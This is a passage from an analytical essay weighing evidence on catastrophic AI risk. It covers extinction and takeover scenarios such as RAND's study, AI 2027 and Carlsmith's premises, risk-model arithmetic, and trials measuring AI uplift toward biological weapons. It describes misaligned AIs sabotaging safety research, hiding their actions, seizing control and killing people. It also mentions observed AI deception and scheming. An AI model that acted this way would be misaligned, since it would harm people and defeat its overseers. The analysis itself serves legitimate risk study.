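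One version of the objection is that large companies want rules their smaller rivals can't afford to follow, which is the effect Howell fears. If so, these companies should favour licences for everyone, like Hawaii's. But the Illinois law that OpenAI and Anthropic supported requires audits only of large developers, so it would do little to keep start-ups out.

Another version of the objection is that companies want mild rules in order to prevent strict ones, and this fits the record better. Under the Illinois law, a developer writes the framework that the auditor checks, so a large company loses little by supporting it. Amodei has asked for more, including a government power to block his own company's releases. That would be expensive for Anthropic if it became law, but so far Anthropic has given up nothing by asking for it. He rejects a pause, which would cost his company the most, though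 the reason he gives is his fear of authoritarian states.

A campaign of fear also doesn't explain some of the companies' behavior. Swoboda and colleagues cite a July 2024 complaint in which whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop employees from warning regulators about safety risks. A company that profits from alarm has little reason to silence people who would add to it. It might still want to control what they say, so the complaint counts only against the simplest form of the theory.

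People on both sides of the debate over restrictions have interests at stake. New Humanist notes that Peter Thiel, one of the first to warn against overregulating AI out of fear, has invested in Palantir and OpenAI. In an older example from Sunstein, European farmers favour restrictions and appeal to precaution to keep out American competitors who grow genetically modified crops. Geoffrey Hinton is harder to fit into this pattern because, according to Swoboda and colleagues, he left Google mainly to criticise the technology companies freely.

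A bad motive can make a warning worthless as evidence, but it does not make the danger any less likely. Suppose the estimated risk of a catastrophe is 3 percent before any warning. An independent tester would warn 90 percent of the time if the danger were real and 10 percent of the time if it were not, so her warning should raise the estimate to about 22 percent. A company that gains from alarm might warn 90 percent of the time if the danger were real and 60 percent of the time if it were not, so its warning should raise the estimate only to about 4.4 percent. If the company would warn either way, the estimate should stay at 3 percent.

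A source's motive matters most when readers have to take its word. They have to do so for Anthropic's account of the cyber campaign in the student's op-ed, because outsiders cannot see everything the company saw. Motive matters much less for an experiment that other researchers can repeat.

### Leaving out the null results

Advocates can also mislead without saying anything false, by citing only the studies with alarming results. Suppose 20 laboratories independently test a harmless model, and each has a 5 percent chance of getting an alarming result by luck. The chance that at least one of them does is 64 percent. An advocate who cites only that result gives readers a false picture of the model.

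Either side could easily do this with Hoes and Gilardi's experiments. A critic could cite only the May result and report that talk of extinction makes people take present harms less seriously, while a campaigner could cite only the February result and report that such talk makes people think AI more capable of causing those harms. Hoes and Gilardi guarded against selective reporting by registering 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if there were no real effects, three or four of that many tests would be expected to pass the usual significance threshold by chance, which is why the corrected figures matter.

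The harm done by selective citation depends on the claim. An advocate needs only one sound demonstration to show that a model can do something dangerous, even if many other attempts failed. But estimating how often the model does it, or how likely a catastrophe is, requires counting every attempt, including the failures. Sceptics who cite failed attempts as proof that a model is safe have a similar problem, because the testers may not have tried hard enough.

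## What extinction scenarios can and cannot show

No laboratory can demonstrate human extinction, so people who fear it have to describe it.

Safety engineers often define a risk by what could happen, how likely it is and how bad the consequences would be. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) applies this definition to AI. A scenario describes what could happen, including the conditions a path to catastrophe needs, and sometimes how bad the consequences would be. It does not show how likely the event is, because a writer can tell an equally coherent story about an event with one chance in ten or one in a billion. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) argues that research on catastrophic AI risk usually expresses uncertainty through narrative instead of probabilities, which makes the research hard to use for setting risk thresholds or comparing policies.

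### RAND's search for a conclusive scenario

In 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published a study of whether AI could kill everyone. The study was an analysis by three people, not a simulation as The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) suggests. The lead author, Michael Vermeer, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team hypothesized that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and dispersed. The team defined extinction as the death of every human being, and examined whether an AI could cause it, not whether one would try.

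The team examined three threats:

- **Nuclear war.** Even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads, some people would probably survive. The explosions could not reach everyone, the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all usable farmland.
- **Pathogens.** A disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The team judged that a combination of pathogens could probably come close to killing everyone exposed. The AI would still have to reach the communities that isolated themselves.
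- **Climate change.** Carbon dioxide would not make the whole planet uninhabitable. A few hundred megatons of much more potent greenhouse gases could, if an AI managed to have them produced without international monitors noticing.

Extinction is much harder to cause than catastrophe, as the figures for disease show. To leave fewer than 4,000 survivors out of 8 billion people, a disease would have to kill all but one person in two million.

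Vermeer's team also concluded that, to cause human extinction, an AI would need the ability to adopt extinction as an objective, control the physical systems that create the threat, persuade humans to help and hide its actions for long enough, and keep operating after society collapsed.

The study therefore could not rule out two paths, but it did not call any of them conclusive. The hypothesis was hard to refute because almost no account of an unprecedented event could be conclusive. The list of capabilities is more useful because researchers can look for each one separately. Vermeer notes that developers have already observed deception and scheming in AI systems, which is relevant to the third capability. The fourth capability is much further off because today's AI depends on people to run its power stations and make its chips.

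Vermeer rejects the precautionary argument for shutting AI down. He says that a shutdown makes sense only if people care little about AI's benefits, and that they care a great deal. This is close to Gardiner's condition on forgone gains, but Vermeer's conclusion doesn't follow from the study, which estimated neither the benefits of AI nor the probability of any scenario. He has a firmer basis for his other recommendations, which are fewer nuclear weapons, limits on potent greenhouse gases and better monitoring for pandemics. Each would block a step toward extinction that his team identified, and would be worth something even if AI never became a threat.

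### Extinction or loss of control

The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that campaigns on such risks, replied that RAND should have studied an AI takeover rather than extinction. Conquerors seldom kill everyone. In 1940 the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered after German bombs killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly 0.01 percent of the population. An AI that gained control of humanity in a similar way could then take as long as it liked to do anything else, including causing extinction. The group also saw no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to the three methods that RAND's researchers thought of.

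This is a strong objection to Vermeer's claim that extinction would be very hard. An AI already in control would have the physical systems it needed and far less reason to hide. The Rotterdam comparison gives less support to the idea that control would last. The Dutch surrendered to an army that could occupy their country, and the occupation ended five years later. Loss of control is existential in the sense used here only if it is permanent, so anyone making this argument has to explain why people could never reverse it.

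Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, separate three outcomes that debates like this one tend to treat as one: the death of all humans, a collapse from which civilisation can't recover, and a permanent loss of human influence over the future. They hold that each step towards any of these outcomes needs its own evidence. For instance, a study showing that an AI can break into a power company's computers is not evidence that a resulting blackout would spread or that nobody could restore power.

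A November 2026 essay in Breakthrough Journal challenges RAND from the other direction. Its two authors have spent years criticising environmentalists' predictions of apocalypse and are sceptical of this one too, but they think extinction is the wrong standard for judging AI safety. That standard excludes RAND's nuclear scenario because there are too few warheads to kill everyone, yet a scenario that could kill hundreds of millions of people, and perhaps billions, would not reassure anyone deciding how to regulate AI.

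RAND also treated the two scenarios inconsistently. It held the number of warheads fixed but let the production of gases grow, though an AI that could secretly take over enough industry to heat the planet could presumably make more warheads too. Different assumptions about what an AI can build could reverse both findings.

The essay predicts that the useful precautions will be less sweeping than those either side of the AI debate has in mind. The scenarios support its claim that a government does not need to settle the question of extinction before it protects nuclear command systems or watches for new diseases. But the essay's standard does not make restrictions on AI unnecessary, since even a costly restriction would be justified if it made a billion deaths appreciably less likely.

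### Two stories of a takeover

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, includes much of what RAND left out. It follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, and a Chinese rival. During 2027 OpenBrain's models learn to automate coding and then AI research, and China steals one of them. Within about a year the models have improved themselves into superintelligence. Staff find signs that the AI is sabotaging research meant to keep it safe, and a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down.

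The story then splits on the committee's vote. If the committee votes to keep racing, misaligned AIs spread through companies and governments, build robots that build more robots, and effectively run everything by 2030. They wait until they can survive without people, then kill almost everyone with a biological weapon. This version meets all four of RAND's conditions, because the AIs take control long before they attack. If the committee votes to slow down, OpenBrain adopts a safer design, which turns out to work.

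In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explains that he and his co-authors wanted to give people something definite to disagree with. They also hoped a story would feel more real than an abstract argument. But each added detail makes a story less likely to come true. They had to choose a specific goal for the AI, for example, and Lifland recalls giving their choice a probability of perhaps 10 or 20 percent. Three independent details at 20 percent each would leave the exact story with a 0.8 percent chance, though its general outline could still be quite likely.

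Choosing the most likely event at every point would create a different problem by making the scenario too calm. Lifland imagines an extraordinary event with a 3 percent chance of happening each month. A writer who always picks the more likely outcome will never include one, yet the chance of at least one such event over two years is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52 percent. Lifland suspects that *AI 2027* was too calm in this way.

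The authors also tried to write a happy ending in which making AI safe takes longer than a few months, but they couldn't find one whose international politics seemed realistic to them. Their slowdown ending therefore depends on a quick technical success. This is a warning to advocates of a short pause, though it is evidence only about what a handful of forecasters could imagine.

Because *AI 2027* contains dates and figures, people can check it. Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, graded its predictions for 2025 in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026). They concluded that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, and that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. The results varied a good deal:

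| Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|
| 85% on a leading coding test by mid-2025, up from 72% | The best score was 74.5% |
| Leading company's yearly revenue reaches $18 billion | OpenAI's reached about $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion by June 2025 | OpenAI reached that value by October |
| OpenBrain leads its rivals by 3 to 9 months | The gap between the top American companies was 0 to 2 months |

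At 65 percent of the pace, the transition from automated coding to superintelligence would come between late 2027 and mid-2029. An adjustment for slower growth in computing power and staff moved the range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

That is a respectable record, although the authors graded their own predictions and a different way of averaging would have given them 75 or 84 percent. But it covers only the scenario's opening months. None of the graded predictions was about whether a superintelligent AI would turn against people or whether it would win. Accurate forecasts of revenue and test scores make the scenario's timetable more credible, but they are very little evidence for its ending.

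*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses its story of Sable, an AI that escapes its developers, only as an illustration. Its case rests on a general argument that present methods cannot control a superintelligence's goals, and that almost any goals it might have would lead to human extinction. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the superintelligence to a strong chess program playing an amateur. A spectator can't predict the program's moves but can be confident that it will win.

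A critic who finds a flaw in Sable's plan has not refuted the book, since a cleverer opponent would find another plan. By the same reasoning, the story adds almost nothing to the argument. The chess comparison also relies on a track record that the AI case lacks. People trust a chess program to win because it has already won countless games, but nobody has observed a superintelligence in action.

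The two works also support different rules. *AI 2027* describes a moment when a government could still choose to slow down, so it can support monitoring and the power to pause. The book leaves no safe way to proceed and calls for an international halt. Staff at the same institute drafted terms for one in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which would stop dangerous advances while keeping today's safe applications available. A legislator who supports that agreement must accept the book's general argument, because the story of Sable cannot justify so broad a restriction.

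### Counting steps and barriers

Tokson breaks the path to extinction into three steps, while Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) uses six premises. Carlsmith argues that by 2070 powerful AI agents will be feasible, people will have strong incentives to build them, and safe agents will be much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive. He also argues that some of the unsafe agents will seek power, that they will disempower humanity, and that this will be an existential catastrophe. A sceptic can reject the conclusion by doubting any one premise.

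Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, three philosophers, turn this around in *AI Survival Stories*. They begin with two premises, that AI will become extremely powerful and that if it does, it will destroy humanity. Then they ask what could make one of them false, and find four ways for humanity to survive:

- Technical plateau: scientific obstacles stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research.
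- Alignment: powerful AI has goals that keep it from destroying humanity.
- Oversight: people reliably detect and disable any AI with destructive goals.

Humanity needs only one of the four barriers to hold. If the barriers are independent, all four fail in 0.5⁴, or 6.25 percent, of cases when each holds half the time, and in 0.1⁴, or 0.01 percent, of cases when each holds 90 percent of the time.

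*The Economics of p(doom)* also uses four probabilities but combines them differently:

P(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

Here p₁ is the chance that transformative AI arrives, p₂ that it then takes over, p₃ that it is misaligned, and p₄ that an aligned AI still refuses correction. In this formula, a takeover leads to doom if the AI is misaligned or refuses correction, whereas for Cappelen and colleagues doom requires both alignment and oversight to fail.

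The table shows the result of giving every step towards disaster the same probability. The 10 percent column applies when each barrier holds 90 percent of the time.

| How the question is divided | Each step 10% | Each step 50% | Each step 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two premises (Cappelen and colleagues) | 1% | 25% | 81% |
| Four steps, two routes (*The Economics of p(doom)*) | 0.19% | 18.75% | 80% |
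| Four barriers (Cappelen and colleagues) | 0.01% | 6.25% | 66% |
| Six premises (Carlsmith) | 0.0001% | 1.6% | 53% |

A person who has no idea and answers 50 percent to every question gets an estimate between 1.6 and 25 percent, depending on the row. Her knowledge of AI is the same in every row, yet many people would accept a 1.6 percent risk and reject a 25 percent one. A consistent person would adjust her answers, since someone who gives each plateau an independent 50 percent chance should give only 25 percent to the premise that AI becomes extremely powerful. People seldom check this, so whoever chooses the list of steps can strongly influence the result. Long lists tend to produce low estimates because few people will give any single step 99 percent.

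The barriers may also fail together. For example, a race between countries could both defeat a ban and leave too little time for work on alignment and oversight. Very low risk estimates depend most on the assumption that the barriers fail independently. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance of a common cause that breaks all four barriers at once, while each barrier's overall reliability stays the same. If each barrier holds half the time, the chance that all four fail rises from 6.25 percent to about 6.9 percent. If each holds 90 percent of the time, it rises from 0.01 percent to about 1 percent. If the barriers always failed together, the figures would be 50 and 10 percent.

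Cappelen and colleagues say their approach shifts the burden of proof to sceptics, who have to explain how humanity will survive. They argue that ruling out any significant risk takes unreasonable confidence in the survival stories. But it takes less confidence than that suggests, because four independent barriers that each hold just over 68 percent of the time bring the risk down to 1 percent. Pessimists have to show that the barriers are weaker than this or that they are linked. Cappelen and colleagues do give a reason to doubt each barrier: money and talent are still pouring into AI, no single country can stop the race, powerful systems would compete with people for resources, and no safety mechanism is perfectly reliable.

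The estimates also cover different periods. Carlsmith's argument ends in 2070, whereas Cappelen and colleagues look ahead a few thousand years, a horizon they stress again when answering critics. The length matters because a system of oversight with a 90 percent chance of surviving any given century has about a 4 percent chance of surviving thirty centuries. Cappelen and colleagues also count near-extinction and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices, which RAND does not. An advocate who compares these estimates without mentioning such differences is treating them as answers to the same question.

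The barriers are most useful to a legislator for showing where a rule would act. A ban supports the cultural plateau, and audits support oversight. If each barrier holds half the time, a rule that raised the reliability of oversight from 50 to 52 percent would lower the total risk from 6.25 to 6 percent, a cut of 0.25 percentage points. That would more than justify the cost of the $1 trillion restriction in the worked example. If each barrier already holds 90 percent of the time, the same two-point improvement would cut the risk by only 0.002 percentage points, far too little to justify the cost.

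### Damage that builds up slowly

All of these scenarios lead to a decisive event. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that AI could also cause an existential catastrophe through accumulation. Smaller harms, such as disinformation, cyberattacks, mass surveillance and lost jobs, would gradually weaken institutions and markets until a shock they could once have absorbed caused them to collapse permanently. This would connect the present harms DAIR's researchers complained about with the extinction warnings they thought were a distraction.

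Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, uses this idea against the survival stories. A technical plateau would stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, but society could keep building existing AI into banks, armies and governments, so people could still face a collapse even if the first barrier held. Suppose the slow route has a 2 percent chance of ending in catastrophe whenever the sudden route does not. The optimist's total then rises from 0.01 percent to about 2 percent, while the total when each barrier has a 50 percent chance of holding rises only from 6.25 to about 8.1 percent.

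Vredenburgh's example is a banking crisis. Banks reduced their cash reserves over decades, and the system kept absorbing shocks because a bank in trouble could borrow from the others. No failure was serious enough to prompt stricter rules until reserves had fallen too far. If AI risk builds up like this, a government that waits for a warning incident may never get one. She suggests that regulators learn from the stress tests central banks now run, and work out how to measure the resilience of other systems.

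The example also shows the weak point of the accumulative hypothesis, since economies usually recover even from financial crises that do great damage. People have observed many of the harms on Kasirzadeh's list, but nobody has observed them combining into an irreversible collapse. The hypothesis gives good reasons for monitoring and for limiting how much essential services depend on the same few models. Justifying a halt to AI research would take much more evidence, and a halt would still leave existing systems in use.

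Vredenburgh then raises a difficulty for the precautionary principle itself. Suppose a regulator acts only on risks above 1 percent, and each of 1,000 new AI systems adds an independent 0.01 percent chance of catastrophe. Each system is far below the threshold, but together they carry a risk of about 9.5 percent. The principle doesn't specify whether to assess the systems individually or together, so it can require caution or allow everything depending on the scope the regulator picks. A statute could settle this by requiring her to assess all the frontier models released in a year together. Vredenburgh doubts that politicians would choose a broad enough scope, given how they have handled climate change.

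Cappelen and colleagues think an accident is more likely to bring about a ban than careful reflection is. Vredenburgh objects that a regulator who kept safety rules weak in the hope of a useful accident would be using the accident's victims as a mere means to protect others. The accident would also have to be bad enough to change policy without being the catastrophe the policy is meant to prevent.

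### Turning scenarios into estimates of loss

Insurers already estimate losses from events that have never happened. In 2024 the American government's terrorism insurance programme asked them to estimate their losses from a hypothetical car bomb that spreads radioactive material over Atlanta. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose doing this routinely for frontier AI. One team would write detailed catastrophe scenarios, and a separate group of underwriters, who price risks for insurers, would estimate the probability and cost of each. Officials would then combine the results, and the process would repeat.

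The underlying model comes from insurance. If one type of catastrophe occurs λ times a year and costs Z, on average, the expected yearly loss is λ × Z. An event expected once in 100 years that costs $10 billion adds $100 million to that loss. Suppose someone then imagines a second event, expected once in 1,000 years, that costs $1 trillion. It adds $1 billion a year, making the total eleven times as large. An analyst who relied only on past events would have counted the second event as zero.

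Carpenter and colleagues expect the process to reduce exaggerated fears too, because an underwriter must decide how much weight to give an implausible story. They therefore want the writers and the underwriters to work independently. They also ask for scenarios with many causes and possible countermeasures, so that officials could see which step a rule might interrupt.

Their precedent supports asking insurers to estimate the cost of a catastrophe, but not its probability. The request specified the attack, so the insurers only had to estimate what the Atlanta bomb would cost them, which they could do from property values and payrolls. Underwriters would have no record of claims from which to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe, so their estimates would be open to the same objection as the forecasters'. The method is most promising for large but limited harms, such as a cyberattack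 that shuts down hospitals or payment systems, because the cost can be calculated and incidents are starting to provide a record. No one would be alive to file a claim after extinction, and the price of insuring against it would still depend almost entirely on a guess about λ.

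## Evidence on AI and biological weapons

A deliberate pandemic is one route to catastrophe that researchers can partly test. It would probably leave survivors, but it could cause a million times as many casualties as the threshold in California's SB 53. Researchers cannot let volunteers build a weapon, so they use written plans, exam questions and harmless laboratory work as substitutes. They aim to measure uplift, meaning how much more people can do with AI than with the internet alone.

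### From a classroom to controlled trials

In 2023 Emily Soice and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had students without scientific training ask chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic. The chatbots gave them information that an attacker could use. But the exercise had no control group, as Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues point out in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026). Without other students who used only a search engine, it could not measure marginal risk, which is the risk that the chatbots added.

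The RAND Corporation's *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) added the missing comparison with internet use alone. Fifteen small teams planned a biological attack, and some of them, chosen at random, could use a language model as well as the internet. The viability of the two groups' plans did not differ significantly (p = 0.64). RAND concluded that the models of the time, from summer 2023, "did not measurably change the risk".

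OpenAI ran a similar trial of GPT-4 with 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. When they used the model, the biologists gained 0.88 points on a ten-point accuracy scale and the students 0.25. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) calls this "at most a mild uplift" and too small to be conclusive.

In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Walsh (2024) warned against treating either study as conclusive. Mouton and colleagues acknowledged that with only 15 teams, one unusually good team can shift the average. Both studies also tested only written work. A team can write a plausible plan without being able to carry out any of it, and someone who writes a poor plan might still learn by trying.

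### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the first large trial in a working laboratory, which ran from June to August 2025 in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Everyone had a four-hour lesson in using language models beforehand.

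Participants worked alone for up to 39 sessions of four hours each. They had a fully equipped laboratory and a list of goals but no instructions, and they had to pick their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. Three of the five tasks made up the core of the trial because together they resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. These tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The scientists who judged the samples did not know which group each one came from.

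The main measure, registered in advance, was the share of people who completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI models did so, as did five of the 76 with only the internet. Some summaries wrongly say that nobody completed all three. Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, also reports success rates for each task.

| Task | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
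| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

The result surprised most forecasters. In a companion survey, biology experts and superforecasters had expected 12 percent of the internet group and 27 percent of the group with models to finish the core tasks.

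### Why a doubling is still possible

The risk ratio, one completion rate divided by the other, was 0.79, so people with models were about a fifth less likely to finish. The 95 percent confidence interval, roughly the range of ratios that fit the data, runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubled it.

The range is so wide because only nine people finished. If two more people with models had finished, the ratio would have been 1.18 instead of 0.79. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 percent, which 153 people would have been enough to tell apart. They calculate that, at the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It would have needed roughly 300 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling of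 the success rate from 6.6 to 13.2 percent.

Hong and colleagues then pooled all five tasks in a statistical model that allows for differences between people and between tasks. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95 percent interval 0.74 to 2.62). For the three core tasks together, the estimate is 1.32 (95 percent interval 0.69 to 2.35). The pooled analysis uses much more of the data, but the researchers devised it after the planned comparison proved uninformative, so it deserves less weight than a registered result.

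Other results also suggest that the models helped. People with models got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and they grew cells about six days sooner. Among those who attended nearly every session, 80 percent of people with models grew cells, compared with 62.5 percent of the others. That was the only task on which success rates differed significantly, and because the researchers compared several tasks, the difference could be due to chance.

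Models from mid-2025 probably helped novices a little, but they do not appear to have made most of them competent. The trial is good evidence against a very large effect, such as a fivefold increase, but it doesn't show that AI adds nothing. It also covers only part of what an attacker would need, because Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants did not have to combine the tasks into a single project. Active Site adds that the harmless virus is generally simpler to make than influenza.

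A smaller trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory had similar results. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports that ten employees with no laboratory experience attempted a routine task with bacteria. Four of the five people with OpenAI's o1 model succeeded within two attempts, compared with three of the five with the internet alone. A difference of one person means very little, and experts helped participants who got stuck.

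As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of novices using that year's models. The AI company Reflection says it is in the early stages of running some. The best laboratory evidence is therefore more than a year old and concerns models that developers have since replaced several times.

### Much larger effects on a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found much more uplift on computer-based tasks. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written questions, and 47 people with scientific backgrounds and programming experience did longer design tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Across eight sets of tasks, novices with models were "4.16× more accurate" than novices with the internet alone.

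That figure appears to be an odds ratio, which is easy to misread. Average accuracy rose about three and a half-fold, from about 5 percent to just over 17 percent. The odds of a correct answer, meaning the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, rose slightly more than fourfold. The effect is large by either measure. On a test of practical virology, novices scored 28 percent with models and 5 percent without them. Experts scored 22 percent without AI, with 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

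The difference in tasks probably explains the gap between this study and the laboratory trial. Better models cannot explain it, because both used models of the same generation, including o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4. A model can answer an exam question almost entirely by itself, and Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often outscored the novices using them. In a laboratory, a person still has to make observations, such as noticing that the cells look unhealthy.

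The one exception in their results, a long virology task, supports this explanation. Novices scored 53 percent with models and 58 percent without. The researchers had given everyone the paper that described the method, so no one had to find it. They suspect this removed much of the models' advantage, but they also accidentally left out part of the instructions, so the result is uncertain.

The two studies are compatible. AI has made much of the knowledge easier to get, but it is not yet clear how much this helps someone do the practical work.

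### Attack plans in 2026

Two companies have since tested whether their own models help people plan an attack. Gupta and colleagues, from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, recruited 527 non-experts and gave them fictional scenarios involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. One group planned with an unreleased Amazon model, another planned without it, and a third planned without it and then used it to revise their plans. Experts scored the plans without knowing who had used the model.

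The criteria for "material uplift" were strict. On at least one measure, the model had to improve both new and revised plans, and each improvement had to be statistically significant and at least a tenth of the scale. The model helped least in biology, where it showed no material uplift. Only the radiological plans met the criteria. Amazon then retrained the model and updated its filters, and reports that the new version no longer met them.

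Strict rules reduce false alarms but can miss smaller effects, so "no material uplift" means the help fell short of a high bar. Experts still rated the model's instruction as at least expert-level in 19 percent of the biological plans, though a model can sound like an expert without making the user's plan much better. The rating matters for the law because SB 53 defines one kind of catastrophic risk by whether a model gives expert-level help.

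In its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Reflection describes testing Beam, a model whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Twenty people without scientific degrees had five hours to write a plan for recreating a dangerous virus, ten using Beam and ten using Kimi K3, a Chinese model with open weights. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi users scored zero. The average score was 0.4 for Beam and 6.6 for Kimi, but one person who scored 56 accounted for about 85 percent of the Kimi group's total.

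Reflection concludes that neither model offers novices material uplift. That is reasonable for the 17 people who scored zero, since a model cannot have raised a score that is still zero. But the study had no group using only the internet, so nobody knows whether the person who scored 56 did so because of the model. That score, which an average of ten scores obscures, matters most for assessing catastrophic risk because one capable attacker is enough to cause a catastrophe.

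### Comparing a model with its rivals

Reflection used the trial to judge Beam's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond that of open models people can already download. It rated this risk "Limited", its term for no material change. Beam scored roughly in line with its rivals on tests of biological knowledge, although it came first of 13 models on one test about human pathogens, with 61 percent. All 13 models beat the human expert reference score of 31 percent on that test.

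Comparing a new model with those already available makes sense for deciding whether one release matters. If ten similar models are available, withholding an eleventh protects hardly anyone. But this comparison also lets risk build up across the industry. Suppose each new model makes an attack 10 percent more likely to succeed than the previous model did, and each developer calls that increase immaterial. After ten releases, the chance of success would be about 2.6 times what it was at the start, though no developer would have reported an increase.

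California legislators chose a different baseline. SB 53 makes an exception for information available elsewhere, but other models of the same kind do not count as a source, so Beam would not be exempt because Kimi K3 is available. To meet the law's standard, a study needs a comparison group with internet access but no AI. The studies by Hong and colleagues and by Gupta and colleagues each included such a group.

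### Is the novice the right person to test?

Most of these trials recruited novices, who critics say are the wrong group. Trained people know which questions to ask and can spot a bad answer, so they should benefit from a better model first. By the time novices succeed in a trial, people with some training may have been benefiting for years. Two past cases give some support to this concern. People with graduate degrees led the biological programme of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, and American investigators blamed the anthrax letters of 2001 on a senior researcher at an army laboratory.

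OpenAI's trial fits this argument, since the biologists gained more than the students, though neither gain was conclusive. The effect has become clearer, by one account of the system card, or safety report, that Anthropic published with Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. In written work on virology and catastrophic scenarios, PhD-level biologists earned 64 percent of the available marks with a model and 37 percent with the internet alone. The difference was statistically significant, but none of the plans was fully viable.

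Anthropic made a stronger claim in its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, saying that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It also judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons. These statements are consistent because a model could save a capable team a lot of time on known methods without helping it invent a new weapon. But Anthropic is reporting on its own product, and written trials cannot measure how much of the gain would carry over to laboratory work.

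The best argument for studying novices is that there are so many of them. Suppose one adult in a million would try to cause a pandemic, and a country has 200 million adults without training in biology and 200,000 with it. It would have 200 untrained would-be attackers and, on average, 0.2 trained ones. The two groups pose an equal danger if a trained attacker is 1,000 times as likely to succeed. That ratio is plausible if novices have almost no chance of success, but it falls quickly if AI gives them even a small chance.

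Novices also differ greatly in ability. In the internet group of the laboratory trial, about 14 people succeeded at assembling DNA and about nine at producing the virus. If these successes had been unrelated, one or two people would have managed both, but at least five did. A few beginners were evidently much more capable than the rest, and they succeeded without AI. AI's average effect on a group of volunteers may be a poor guide to its effect on people like them.

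Trials of trained people would therefore add more than another trial of beginners, but they are harder to run. Experts vary widely, from a biologist three years past a doctorate to a professor with twenty years in virology, and random assignment balances such differences only in large groups. One solution is to have each person do two similar tasks, one with a model and one without, and compare the results. In a post for METR, a research group that tests AI systems, a co-author of the laboratory trial calls for work on expert studies to start now.

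### Knowledge or skilled hands

A related dispute is about what stops an attacker. Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that for an untrained person the main barrier is often skill, which comes from practice, and that knowledge matters less. An early version of their study used a model that could process images and speak. It repeatedly gave volunteers instructions to press a red button on equipment that had none. If skill is the barrier, a chatbot that only supplies information should cause little concern.

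The laboratory trial gives some support to this view. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, presumably because watching someone do a procedure teaches more than reading about it. Participants who used the models more did not do better at growing cells. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with models became somewhat less confident that the models were helping, while those without them became more convinced that models would have helped.

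But the results for individual tasks fit poorly with the idea that skill is all that matters. Growing cells depends heavily on practice and careful handling, and Hong and colleagues had expected beginners to find it hard. More than half of them managed it with the internet alone, and the models seemed to help most with this task. Far more people failed at assembling DNA, which requires analysing genetic sequences and choosing the right materials, and the models often got both wrong.

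Part of the barrier in 2025 was therefore that the models lacked enough information, which developers can fix faster than they can teach people to handle equipment. In tests that Reflection ran in 2026, 11 of 13 open models solved all ten problems in a computer-based test of DNA design at least once in three tries. Nobody has checked those designs in a laboratory, but the null result from 2025 may be partly due to a weakness that newer models no longer have, which is a good reason to repeat the trial.

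### What a company's safeguards prove

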